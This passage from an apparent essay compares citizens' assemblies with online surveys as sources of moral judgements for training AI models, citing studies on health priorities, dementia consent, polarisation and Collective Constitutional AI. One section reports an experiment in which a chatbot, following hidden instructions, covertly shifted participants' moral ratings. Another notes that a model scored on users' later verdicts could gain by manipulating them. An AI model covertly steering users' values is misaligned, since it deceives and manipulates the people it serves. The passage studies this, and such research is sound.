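Opponents of abortion objected more to what the Irish members heard than to how Red C had recruited them. Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government* reported that the Pro Life Campaign called the assembly a "farce" that had given up any pretence of balance. In *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*, SPUC, a British anti-abortion group, pointed to speakers from BPAS, which runs abortion clinics, and the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights.

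Laffoy replied that she had chosen expert speakers for their knowledge and their ability to present facts impartially. The exception was ethics, where members heard an overview of ethical reasoning and then a pro-life and a pro-choice case. She also said she had sought balance among the 17 groups and pointed out that all the papers were public.

Publication lets critics check a speaker's figures, but balance also depends on which subjects are covered. The second and third weekends covered rape, fatal fetal abnormalities and Irish women who travelled to Britain for abortions. These are some of the cases in which a near-total ban is hardest to defend. Members had asked for this information, which is a good reason to provide it, but testimony on these subjects could still move opinion further than testimony on others, even if all of it is accurate.

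The English organisers used a stricter procedure. Four advisers with differing views on assisted dying reviewed the material. The jurors knew in advance whether each speaker would inform them or argue for a position, and advocates always appeared in opposing pairs. Leah Holmes Consulting, which observed every session, concluded that the organisers had maintained balance throughout. The Nuffield Council commissioned this evaluation, though the evaluation also drew on questionnaires and interviews with jurors and speakers.

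Even a careful evaluation cannot measure how much the choice of witnesses affected the verdict. To find out, organisers would have to run two similar assemblies on the same question, each with a different but defensible list of witnesses. If the verdicts differed by more than chance would explain, a model trained on either verdict would partly learn the organisers' choices.

### Assemblies on AI

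Interest in using assemblies for AI is growing, mostly to decide how governments should control it. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, an introduction to an interview with the Taiwanese politician Audrey Tang, Frazier (2026) argues that polls show only broadly which rules people would support. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. In September 2026 it was still designing a toolkit for holding such assemblies.

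Some deliberating groups have considered questions closer to how a system should judge. In 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should give up some accuracy so that people could understand their decisions. Jurors mostly put accuracy first in medical cases, such as matching donated kidneys to patients, and gave explanations at least as much weight in cases about job applications and criminal justice. They were deciding what kind of system to use and did not consider which patient it should favour.

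An assembly on how a model should judge would have to answer questions like the one about the two kidney patients, or whether a chatbot should tell someone to reveal a friend's affair. The three assemblies on abortion and assisted dying chose between a few legal options, and the Irish members still needed a whole weekend to settle the ballot papers and vote. Chatbots are used in far more situations than any group could discuss one by one, so members would probably have to agree on general principles and test them on a limited number of cases. Developers would then have to apply those principles to cases the members had never considered.

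## How deliberating groups compare with online surveys

A developer who held an assembly on how a chatbot should make moral judgements would probably also have survey answers to some of the same questions, and the two sets of answers would sometimes disagree. Which set to train on depends on why they disagree. Even when the assembly and the survey group get the same questions and options, the groups differ in five ways, and each difference needs its own comparison.

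| What differs | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Who answers | Give volunteers for the mini-public and a random sample of the public the same survey, before either group learns anything |
| What they know | Send a briefing to a random half of the survey's respondents |
| How long they think | Brief everyone, then have a random half answer at once and the rest a week later |
| Whether they discuss | Give everyone the same briefing and the same amount of time, and have a random half discuss the question |
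| Whether they answer to others | After a discussion, have a random half answer in private and the rest in front of their group |

Suppose 50% of survey respondents would give heavy drinkers lower priority for treatment, but only 30% of a mini-public would. Perhaps 6 points of the 20-point gap arose because the mini-public's volunteers were more lenient from the start, 8 from the briefing, 1 from the extra time, 3 from the discussion and 2 from the show of hands. But the volunteers' leniency could also account for all 20 points, or the briefing could have lowered support by 30 points and the discussion raised it by 10. The two percentages show only the total of the five effects. Even if separate experiments measured each effect, the results might not add up to 20 points, because a briefing may have more effect on people who go on to discuss it.

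### Priorities for smokers and drinkers

Most of the studies that come closest to a fair test on moral questions are about whom to treat first in health care. For *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting* (1999), Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson invited 1,000 randomly chosen patients of two general practices in York. Of the 207 who accepted, the researchers selected 72, balanced by age and sex, and 60 came. They met in ten groups for two sessions of about two hours, two weeks apart. Each person filled in a questionnaire near the start of the first session and another at the end of the second. The moderators supplied no new information, so a briefing can't explain any effect.

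At first, about half the participants wanted to give lower priority to patients who smoked, drank heavily or used illegal drugs. By the end, many of them wanted to treat these patients like everyone else. Across the 21 characteristics in the questionnaire, participants moved from favouring or disfavouring a group to giving it equal priority 105 times, and moved the other way only 17 times. Random wavering around settled opinions would have produced similar numbers in both directions. However, the study had no control group, and answering the same questions twice may be enough to make people more cautious.

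Drinking is also one of the three traits in Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey, in which respondents had to choose one of two patients and could not give them equal priority.

Participants' answers to a more general question did not become more lenient. At the start, 17 of the 60 wanted lower priority for people largely responsible for their own illness, and at the end 21 did. In total, 18 people changed their answers. Nine moved from equal to lower priority, and six moved from lower to equal. The other three had wanted to give such patients higher priority and no longer did. Perhaps participants came to doubt that smokers and drinkers are responsible for their illnesses, but the questionnaire did not cover this. A model trained on answers to the general question might therefore treat a heavy drinker differently from one trained on answers to the specific question.

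The answers also depended on who took part. Only 13% of smokers would have given heavy drinkers lower priority, compared with 44% of non-smokers, so a group with few smokers would probably have been harsher on drinkers.

### Four kinds of deliberation against reading alone

A control group that only reads the briefing can show what the rest of the process adds. *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare* (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial that included such a group, with 1,338 participants in four parts of the United States. The main question was whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision regardless of the medical evidence, or whether society should sometimes set limits.

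Everyone received the same reading material. One group only read it, and the others also took part in one of four kinds of deliberation. The table's knowledge column gives the rise in the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns give the change in attitudes, on a five-point scale, beyond the change in the reading-only group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from reading alone.

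| Method | Time and form | Rise in knowledge | "Knowing the evidence is important" | "Evidence should come before preferences" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 1 hour at home | 8.1 | – | – |
| Brief citizens' deliberation | 2 hours in person | 12.5* | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Online deliberative poll | 5 hours over four weekly sessions | 10.7 | 0.14* | 0.00 |
| Community deliberation | 5 hours in person, about 1 online | 11.6 | 0.11* | 0.10 |
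| Citizens' panel | 20 hours in person over three days | 17.2* | 0.27* | 0.23* |

Deliberation shifted some attitudes, but not by much. Only the 20-hour panel moved people on whether evidence should come before a patient's preferences, which is the most demanding of these claims. (Carman and colleagues also report a combined effect of 0.55 for the question about knowing the evidence. That is roughly the sum of the four separate effects, whose average is 0.14.)

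None of the methods significantly changed answers about the case the researchers wrote to pose moral trade-offs. In it, a busy regional hospital gets better results than a small local one, and participants considered, for example, whether insurers should require children who need heart surgery to go to the busy one. Carman and colleagues attributed the lack of change to the case's complexity. Another possibility is that people changed their answers in opposite directions, since some participants put clinical results first and others cared more about personal, respectful treatment. The researchers compared averages, which would hide such changes.

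Participants thought the experience had affected their opinions, with average ratings between 3.0 and 3.4 on a four-point scale. These ratings fit poorly with attitude shifts of a tenth or a quarter of a point, unless many individual changes cancelled out or people overestimated how much they had changed. The researchers did not survey participants again later, so the trial cannot show whether any of the shifts lasted. They also assigned some late recruits to the reading group without full randomisation, and used statistical weights to correct for the resulting differences.

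### Online or face to face

Online deliberation costs less than bringing people together, but the trial suggests it may change some views less. The online groups talked by teleconference for about as long as the community groups met, and the two had similar results on two of the three questions about evidence. On the third, whether medical research matters more than a doctor's knowledge of the patient, the community groups shifted by 0.22 points and the online groups by 0.05. Only the community groups' shift differed significantly from reading alone.

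This does not establish that meeting in person works better. Carman and colleagues compared each method only with reading, not with the other methods, and one method can reach statistical significance while another misses it even when their effects are similar. The groups also had different access to experts. The online groups heard recorded answers, while the community groups could write to experts on a discussion board between their two meetings. For a fair test, researchers would have to randomly assign people to take the same programme, with the same experts, either by video or in person. Comparing the Stanford forums on AI with the weekend in Dallas would not be a fair test, because their topics and participants were different.

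### Consent for people with dementia

Research on advanced dementia often needs patients who can no longer give consent, so family members may have to decide for them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, asked people aged 50 or over in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan, what they would want for themselves and their relatives. The researchers assigned 503 people at random to three groups:

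- A deliberation group of 212 people, whose members were invited to a full day with two expert talks, questions and three moderated discussions at tables of five to seven.
- An education group of 141 people, who received the experts' slides and notes by post.
- A control group of 150 people, who only answered the surveys.

Everyone answered the questions about a month before the event, around the day itself and about a month afterwards. The table shows the share of all participants who were willing at the start to take part in each kind of study if they developed dementia. It also shows each group's change relative to the control group, in points on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The first figure is from the survey around the day of the event and the second from the survey a month later.

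| Proposed study | Willing at the start | Deliberation | Written information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fluid test | 84% | +0.30, +0.26 | +0.01, −0.01 |
| New drug | 92% | +0.23, +0.19 | −0.03, −0.07 |
| Vaccine | 55% | +0.28, +0.21 | +0.08, −0.12 |
| Gene transfer by brain surgery | 48% | +0.21, +0.27 | +0.17, +0.01 |

All the effects of deliberation were statistically significant, but none of the effects of written information were. The figures may understate the effect of deliberation on those who attended. A quarter of the deliberation group did not attend, but the researchers kept them in the analysis so that the groups stayed comparable. If the absentees answered as the control group did, an average effect of 0.30 across the whole group means an effect of about 0.40 among those who attended.

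Enrolling a relative who cannot consent is more clearly a moral question than volunteering oneself, which is partly a matter of taste. The written information did raise willingness to enrol a relative at first, by 0.20 points for the vaccine study and 0.25 for gene transfer, but neither effect remained a month later. Deliberation raised willingness for all four studies, and all four effects were still statistically significant after a month, although three had shrunk.

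The difference between the deliberation and education groups cannot be attributed to discussion alone, because the deliberation group also heard live talks and could question the experts. The education group only had slides to read, and may not have read them. A fourth group that heard the talks but held no discussions would have shown how much of the difference was due to discussion.

*Deliberative assessment of surrogate consent in dementia research* (2010) describes a related trial with 178 people who cared for or made decisions for someone with dementia. The researchers asked them whether society should let families consent to such research on a patient's behalf. Most supported this from the start. Support rose after a day of deliberation and was still higher a month later, while it did not rise in the control group. Participants' views also shifted on the more personal questions of what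 they would decide for themselves or their own relative, but those shifts had faded after a month.

In a talk titled *Research Involving Adults With Impaired Decision-Making Capacity*, Scott Kim, who also led the Ann Arbor trial, reported how many people would allow family consent after a day of deliberation, from 68% for gene transfer to 97% for the new drug. In an earlier national survey of older Americans, support ranged from 67.5% to 82.5%. The difference between the two sets of figures doesn't measure the effect of deliberation, because the deliberators had volunteered for a day-long event and Kim gave no figures for their views beforehand.

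### Consent for biobanks

Deliberation made participants in the dementia trials more willing to support research, but it does not always have this effect. Biobanks store donated tissue for later studies. Many ask for *broad consent*, which means a donor agrees once to a wide range of future research. In *Biobanks and the Moral Concerns of Donors*, De Vries, Ryan and colleagues (2018) describe three deliberations they held with 180 participants on whether biobanks should accommodate donors' moral objections to some kinds of research.

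In a trial on the same subject, researchers again assigned people at random to deliberation, written information or a control group, and asked them to judge five consent policies. Those who deliberated became less likely to accept broad consent. Their odds of calling it the best policy were about a third (0.34) of the comparison group's odds. If 40% of the comparison group had chosen broad consent, that ratio would mean about 18% of the deliberators had. But the deliberators also became less likely to accept the opposite policy, asking donors again before every study, and turned to options in between.

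Some of these doubts had also appeared in a conventional survey. *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* reports a survey of a representative sample of the US population, in which substantial minorities found each policy unacceptable. Respondents also read about research that might trouble them, such as work to make abortions safer, and said whether they would still give broad consent. A survey can therefore present people with a moral objection they might not have considered, without a meeting.

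The results for written information are less encouraging. Reading raised knowledge in Carman's trial but hardly changed attitudes, and in Ann Arbor it had no lasting effect, which is consistent with the New Haven experiment.

### Whether a sample can speak for everyone else

The fourth claim in the argument for considered judgements was that a sample's verdicts can stand for the public's. They could not if the outcome depended heavily on who sat at which table, but two studies suggest that it doesn't. Carman and colleagues ran 76 groups and found that mostly less than 2% of the variation in outcomes lay between groups rather than between members of the same group. Dolan and colleagues likewise found that changes of view in York were scattered across the groups, with no group shifting in its own direction. These findings concern private answers after discussions on a common agenda. They do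 not show that groups with a different briefing, or groups that had to agree on a verdict, would reach the same conclusions.

A bigger worry, as with the English jury, is that volunteers may be more open to persuasion than other people. In Ann Arbor, 29% of the eligible people the researchers contacted agreed to join. The volunteers' initial views resembled those in the national survey, but they could still have been more willing to change them.

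The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises an objection to mini-publics that would apply even with a perfect sample. Suppose Maya thinks heavy drinkers should get lower priority for a kidney, and a random sample of citizens thought so too before they deliberated. Afterwards, 65% of them favour equal priority. Because Maya didn't hear what they heard, she can't tell whether she would have joined the 65% or stayed with the 35%, and nobody has given her a reason to change her mind. Lafont argues that if a government adopts the sample's conclusion because the sample reached it, it asks Maya to defer blindly. The problem also grows as deliberation succeeds, because the more the participants change their views, the less they resemble the people they are supposed to represent.

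Fishkin's answer is that a deliberating sample, if organisers draw it well, shows what the public would conclude under good conditions for thinking, rather than what it thinks now. The sample's conclusions therefore carry weight as a recommendation. Maya does not have to obey or believe them, but she and her representatives can learn something from them about where the arguments lead people like her, much as a patient can learn from hearing that most people who studied a treatment closely decided against it.

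Fishkin's answer works when someone accountable makes the final decision. The Irish assembly's proposal on abortion went through parliament and then to a referendum, where every voter could vote against it. A company that trains a chatbot on a mini-public's verdicts usually has no such step, so the group's recommendation becomes the rule once the company adopts it. The company could publish the group's reasons so that Maya can judge them. But the trials suggest that reading often won't change people's minds, so the public and the deliberators may still disagree even after everyone has had access to the same arguments. The fourth claim is therefore more plausible as an estimate of what people would think than as a justification for deciding for them.

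The participants in York also seem to have had doubts. After their discussions, fewer wanted the public to have more say over health priorities, and fewer wanted managers to have less say.

### What surveys do better

Online surveys reach more people than deliberating groups do. Even with a random sample, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points with 60 respondents, compared with about 2 points with 2,000. The larger sample also lets researchers look separately at small groups such as transplant patients.

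Online surveys are also much cheaper and quicker per answer than deliberating groups. Dolan and colleagues noted that a single citizens' jury could cost as much as £20,000 in the 1990s. The 98 people who attended Carman's citizens' panels spent 20 hours each, or 1,960 hours in total, on one main question and five case studies. At the kidney survey's pace of at most 15 seconds per decision, they could have cast at least 470,000 votes in that time. A company that needs judgements on thousands of different chatbot replies cannot hold a discussion about each.

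A survey respondent can also give an unpopular answer without anyone knowing. Someone who drinks heavily may not want to explain to six strangers why drinking should not count against a patient. A survey counts every answer equally, whereas confident people tend to have more influence in a discussion.

Fewer recruits take part when events are long. In Carman's trial, 91% of those assigned to reading took part, compared with 68% to 75% of those assigned to different kinds of deliberation. Across the whole trial, 79% of recruits with a college degree took part, and 68% of those who had not studied beyond high school. Participants' knowledge seems to have risen by similar amounts regardless of race, ethnicity or education, according to *Study Finds ‘Public Deliberation’ Effectively Captures Informed Views*, an announcement by AIR, the institute that ran the trial.

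### When a single-round survey is good enough

A survey is the right tool when a developer wants to know how people react now, for example whether they find a reply rude, because deliberation would change that reaction.

A survey is also adequate when deliberation is unlikely to overturn the result. Before deliberating, 92% of participants in Ann Arbor were willing to join the drug trial, so even a large shift against it would have left a majority in favour. Most people were also willing to let a relative overrule their stated wishes about taking part in research, and deliberation either left this willingness unchanged or raised it. Kim and colleagues took this as support for the results of ordinary surveys. For gene transfer, however, 48% were willing to take part, so a small shift could create a majority in favour.

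Even a large majority can disappear when people deliberate. In Dallas, a large Republican majority for one immigration proposal was gone after a weekend. A large majority is more likely to last if people already know the main facts and have heard the other side. It is less likely to last if the question is new to them, or if it invites a quick judgement about people whom many blame for their own troubles, such as smokers and drinkers.

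Developers can test which of their questions a survey is enough to settle. They could draw a random selection of questions from a large survey, put them to a deliberating group and a control group, and see how far the answers move. If answers move by 3 points on questions that the survey decided by 30, the survey is enough for similar questions, but if they move by 20, those kinds of question are worth the expense of a discussion.

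## How to tell learning from social pressure

If answers move by 20 points after a discussion, developers need to know why before they train a model on them. Suppose Nora at first wants heavy drinkers to get lower priority for a donated kidney, but favours equal priority after an afternoon of discussion. She may have learned that genes partly explain alcoholism and decided that drinkers are less to blame than she had thought. Or she may have wanted to agree with the others at her table. Her questionnaire answers would be the same either way, so researchers need other evidence to tell which happened.

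| Cause of the change | What happens | What researchers would observe |
|---|---|---|
| A better reason | Nora accepts a fact or argument that she had not weighed before | She can name it, and her answers to related questions change to fit |
| A wish to fit in | She moves towards the others to win approval or avoid friction | The change shrinks when she answers in private |
| A dominant speaker | One member's confidence or status sways the rest | Groups with the same briefing move in different directions, each towards its most forceful member |
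| A slanted briefing or moderator | One side's case reaches the group weakened or not at all | Most groups move the same way, but the result changes with another briefing or moderator |
| Fatigue | She stops weighing some of the details | Her answers become simpler late in the session, and the earlier pattern returns after a rest |

None of these signs is conclusive. Members of the Munich groups showed in their private answers that they had not accepted their groups' verdicts. But people who want to belong to a group may come to share its beliefs, and then their private answers will change too.

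### Group polarisation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that members of a deliberating group usually end up further in the direction they already leaned, which he calls the *law of group polarisation*. If five friends each think that chatbots should be fairly cautious about medical advice, the law predicts that after talking they will want chatbots to be very cautious. In *On a danger of deliberative democracy*, Sunstein calls this effect striking but much neglected.

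In the best-known test, described in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. In the working paper of the same title, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie add that the division between the cities grew and that opinions within the groups became more alike.

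*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, reports that even people's anonymous opinions became more extreme and more uniform after like-minded discussion, so politeness alone does not explain the shift. But the participants had probably heard mostly arguments for their own side, so the one-sided information they gave each other may have swayed them. The two cities moved in opposite directions on the same questions, so they cannot both have moved towards the correct answers.

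Arguments can also push very different groups in the same direction. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members and found that juries' awards were systematically higher than the amount their median member had favoured beforehand. They attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that gives arguments for higher awards an advantage. If they are right, jurors were responding to arguments, as deliberation requires. But if arguments for more money tend to win whatever the facts, the increase is weak evidence of what a particular victim deserves.

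### The reply from deliberative polls

Proponents of deliberative polling answered with data from 21 polls. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and calculated three quantities for each group on each issue:

- *Homogenisation* is the fall in the standard deviation, which measures how widely members' answers spread around their average.
- *Polarisation* is the movement of the group's average away from 0.5, towards the end of the scale it was already closer to.
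- *Domination* is the movement of the group's average towards the initial average of its socially advantaged members. The researchers looked separately at men, people with more education and people with higher incomes, and then at all three advantages combined.

A negative value means the opposite happened. Suppose four people start at 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and finish at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Their average rises from 0.65 to 0.75, so polarisation is 0.10. The standard deviation falls from 0.30 to 0.11, so homogenisation is about 0.18. If only the last two people are graduates, the group's average has also moved 0.10 towards the graduates' initial average of 0.9, which counts as domination.

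The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 groups, covering 2,601 group-issue pairs. Opinions became more alike in 59.5% of these pairs, but average homogenisation was only 0.013. Groups polarised in 45.4% of cases and moderated slightly more often. They moved towards their advantaged members in 45% to 48% of cases, depending on the kind of advantage. People still changed their opinions, with the average answer moving by 0.20, or most of a step on a five-point scale.

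In a separate experiment at American town halls, researchers seated people at random tables to discuss fiscal policy. They also found patterns that did not fit Sunstein's law.

These results are compatible with those from Colorado. Deliberative polls take several precautions against one-sided discussion and pressure to conform. The Colorado groups lacked at least one of these, a mixture of views. Sunstein's law therefore seems to describe like-minded groups better than well-designed mini-publics, although the comparison cannot show which precaution matters most.

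The proponents also take the absence of a strong pattern as a sign that participants weighed the arguments, but this inference is weaker. If a slanted briefing moved every group by 0.1 towards giving drinkers lower priority, groups that already leaned that way would polarise and groups that leaned the other way would moderate. The two effects could cancel out in the average. The domination measure would also miss a forceful speaker who was neither male nor well educated nor well off.

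Moderation isn't proof of learning either, although Lindell notes that researchers normally see it as the desirable outcome. A group in 1800 that began with doubts about slavery and ended up demanding its abolition would have polarised for good reasons. Lindell also cites studies in which people who knew less changed their opinions more. They had the most to learn, but may also have been the most willing to defer to others.

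A better test would link changes of opinion to the arguments people heard. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) does this and suggests that participants selectively took up well-reasoned arguments, a pattern that measures of polarisation may miss. But different definitions of a good argument were related to the outcome in different ways, so the researcher's choice of definition affects the conclusion.

### Checking whether reasons and verdicts fit

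Another approach is to ask people for both their reasons and their verdicts. Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, proposed that deliberation should aim for a shared understanding of the issue rather than a consensus, similar to List and colleagues' meta-agreement. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, developed the Deliberative Reason Index to measure this. The index is high when any two people agree about the options to the same extent that they agree about the considerations.

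One case was a citizens' jury on a rough track through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. The jurors sorted statements such as "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas such as the Daintree" by how much they agreed with them. They then ranked five options, from closing the track to upgrading it to a bitumen road. Studies of this kind usually use 20 to 40 statements and fewer than ten options.

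For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their orderings of the statements are, and then how similar their rankings of the options are. Both figures are correlations, which equal 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The gap is the difference between the two correlations, ignoring its sign. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives a formula that amounts to

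index = 1 − 2 × (average gap across all pairs)

Suppose three jurors each rank three considerations and three options for a track. Omar and Petra both put the forest first, access to remote places second and tourism last. Omar would most like to close the track, then keep it as it is, then pave it. Quinn's rankings are both the reverse of Omar's. Petra would most like to keep the track, then pave it, then close it, which fits poorly with her concern for the forest. During the discussion she learns that erosion from the track is damaging coral reefs. She still wants to keep it, but now prefers closing it to paving it.

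| Pair | Considerations | Options before | Gap before | Options after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and Petra | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Omar and Quinn | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Petra and Quinn | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The average gap falls from 1 to 0.33, so the index rises from −1 to 0.33. All three jurors have the same favourites as before, so a vote for the best option would have shown no change.

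Niemeyer and colleagues found that the index rose in the vast majority of 19 deliberative forums. Time spent at the start on building the group and its norms of discussion helped most, especially when the issue was complex. When organisers skipped this step on a complex issue, a plan for the forum to influence policy directly may have made the reasoning worse.

The index can detect some kinds of social pressure. If Omar adopted Quinn's ranking of the options just to end the argument, but still put the forest first among his reasons, the index would fall. But if Omar and Petra copied both of Quinn's lists, every correlation would be 1 and the index would reach its maximum. A dominant speaker or a slanted briefing could therefore raise the index by changing people's reasons and verdicts together.

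Flechtner, who has used the index on groups of language models, also points out that researchers who don't separately measure a group's initial diversity can mistake agreement among people who were already similar for the integration of different views. The index describes a whole group, as the methods chapter *Deliberative reason index* explains, so it does not identify which members changed their minds for good reasons.

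### A chatbot that changed moral verdicts

A change in moral judgement that lasts for weeks may not be a sign of learning. It might look like one because social conformity often fades quickly. In a 2014 experiment, people conformed to others' opinions for no more than three days. But *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that lasting changes are learning.

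Researchers recruited 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, to rate the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. One act was a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In half of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to shift the rating, following instructions hidden from participants. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other half, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts once more.

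| Conversation | First rating | Straight afterwards | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues say that the effects strengthened over the two weeks. Their standardised effect sizes did grow, but the ratings did not change significantly between the second and third surveys. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway. This drift doesn't explain the immediate shifts, because ratings that started at similar levels did not shift after neutral conversations. But two weeks later, the high ratings in the neutral condition had fallen too. The evidence that the effects lasted is therefore weaker than the evidence for the immediate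 shifts, and the evidence that they grew is even weaker.

The researchers also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. Their evidence is that participants rated the two kinds of conversation about equally likeable and convincing. But nobody asked participants whether they had noticed an attempt to persuade them, and some may have noticed without minding.

The chatbot's method looked a lot like good moderation. It was instructed to act as a neutral coach, ask for the person's reasons, offer comparisons and make the rating "more justified and more reflective". People could easily feel afterwards that they had reflected, though the researchers did not measure this. But the person's first rating alone determined which way the chatbot argued. Someone who gave the teacher a 3 would hear about harm and a teacher's duties, while someone who gave an 8 would hear about pressure on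 the teacher and whether the harm was reversible. Both might have felt equally reflective afterwards, despite hearing opposite arguments.

Participants may still have learned something. Each may have heard considerations they had neglected, and those who started at opposite ends moved closer together. To find out, researchers could give everyone the best considerations on both sides, or reveal the chatbot's instructions and ask people whether they stand by their new ratings. The experiment included a partial check of whether the new verdicts fitted people's other views, since participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. Punishment ratings did not change significantly when the chatbot argued for leniency, and when it argued for strictness they did not rise significantly until the two-week survey. If people had come to see an act as less wrong, they would probably have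 wanted less punishment for it. However, Teng and colleagues note that the chatbot's instructions targeted only immorality and that people judge punishment partly on other grounds.

### Which verdict a model should follow

When someone's moral judgement changes, a developer can train a model on the earlier judgement, the later one or a mix of both. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that the choice depends on whether the change was "legitimate", for example because the person reflected or adopted new values.

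The case for the later verdict is that the person usually knows more by then. Nora still knows everything she knew before the discussion, and she has also learned about the causes of alcoholism. A system that kept applying her old verdict would be enforcing a view she now rejects, and she would have good reason to stop trusting it. Some training methods already give recent choices more weight. But a fixed rule like this also gives more weight to choices people made because they were tired or manipulated. It could even reward manipulation, because if developers score a chatbot by how well it matches users' later verdicts, it can raise its score by changing those verdicts to ones that are easier to match.

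The earlier verdict is less exposed to social pressure, and it is the better guide when fatigue caused the change. But always following it would make deliberation pointless. The model would be trained on Anna's mistake about skin cancer even after a doctor had corrected it.

Averaging the judgements from before and after a discussion can produce a view the group never held. Suppose 70% of a group want lower priority for drinkers before a discussion and 30% do afterwards. The average is 50%, although there was a clear majority both times. Averaging makes more sense when people's answers change only at random.

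A more promising approach is to choose between the earlier and later verdicts case by case. Developers would use the later verdict when there is good evidence that the person learned something, use the earlier one when there are signs of pressure or fatigue, and ask again when the cause of the change is unclear. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests giving people more cases if their views are still forming, or pointing out where their answers conflict.

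A change of mind is legitimate only if the person has at least heard the strongest replies to the argument that persuaded her. She should also be able to say what changed her mind, and be willing to change it back if that turned out to be false. Researchers could test this by asking Nora to reconsider her verdict after reading that genes have little to do with alcoholism, as long as they told her afterwards that this was untrue. If she had given that claim as her reason and still kept her new verdict, the claim was probably not what changed her mind, or she had since found another reason.

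She should also still endorse the verdict after she finds out who chose the arguments she heard, and why. This test would expose a hidden aim like the chatbot's, but someone who has been thoroughly won over may endorse the persuasion too. Her testimony is therefore not enough to tell learning from social pressure, and organisers would also need to repeat the discussion with other moderators and briefings.

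## How collective preferences have been used to train models

Since 2023, AI companies and researchers have asked members of the public, as well as hired raters, how a model should behave. These projects could supply considered judgements, but most collected something closer to single-round votes. Only one of the three largest reported training a language model on the result.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

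In *Constitutional AI*, a method used by Anthropic, a language model makes many of the comparisons that people make in ordinary RLHF, using a written list of principles called a constitution. The model receives two answers and a principle, such as to choose the more respectful answer, and its choices become preference data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this improves transparency, because the public can read and debate a list of principles more easily than the choices of crowdworkers.

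Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project then asked the public to supply the list. They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants could add their own after voting 30 times. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

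Participants read one another's statements but did not discuss them, and nobody asked them to vote again. Huang and colleagues suggested that deliberation between participants could yield "a more reflective public voice".

To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They then scored each statement:

consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

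They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The cutoff score was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed the support of about 85% of each (0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.723).

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes this process as a kind of majority rule, but the scoring is stricter than that. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one would score only 0.57 and be excluded. However, the rule protects only minorities large and distinct enough to show up as a group. It also excludes the most divisive questions, so the model gets no guidance from the public on them. Few statements were divisive, though. On the median statement, the shares of votes for and against were 75 percentage points apart.

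The researchers reworded the chosen statements as instructions and trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities.

The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The largest gap in these ratings was 22 Elo points, which means raters would prefer the higher-rated model in about 53% of comparisons. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model declined to answer. On questions from opinion surveys,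 however, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans of every political leaning. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion.

These differences are in bias, tone and willingness to answer. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the model's verdicts on moral cases had moved closer to the public's, and they had no direct measure of how well a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. The experiment also cannot show that public input caused the differences, because a constitution rewritten by another team at Anthropic might have produced differences just as large.

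### Voting on which value is wiser

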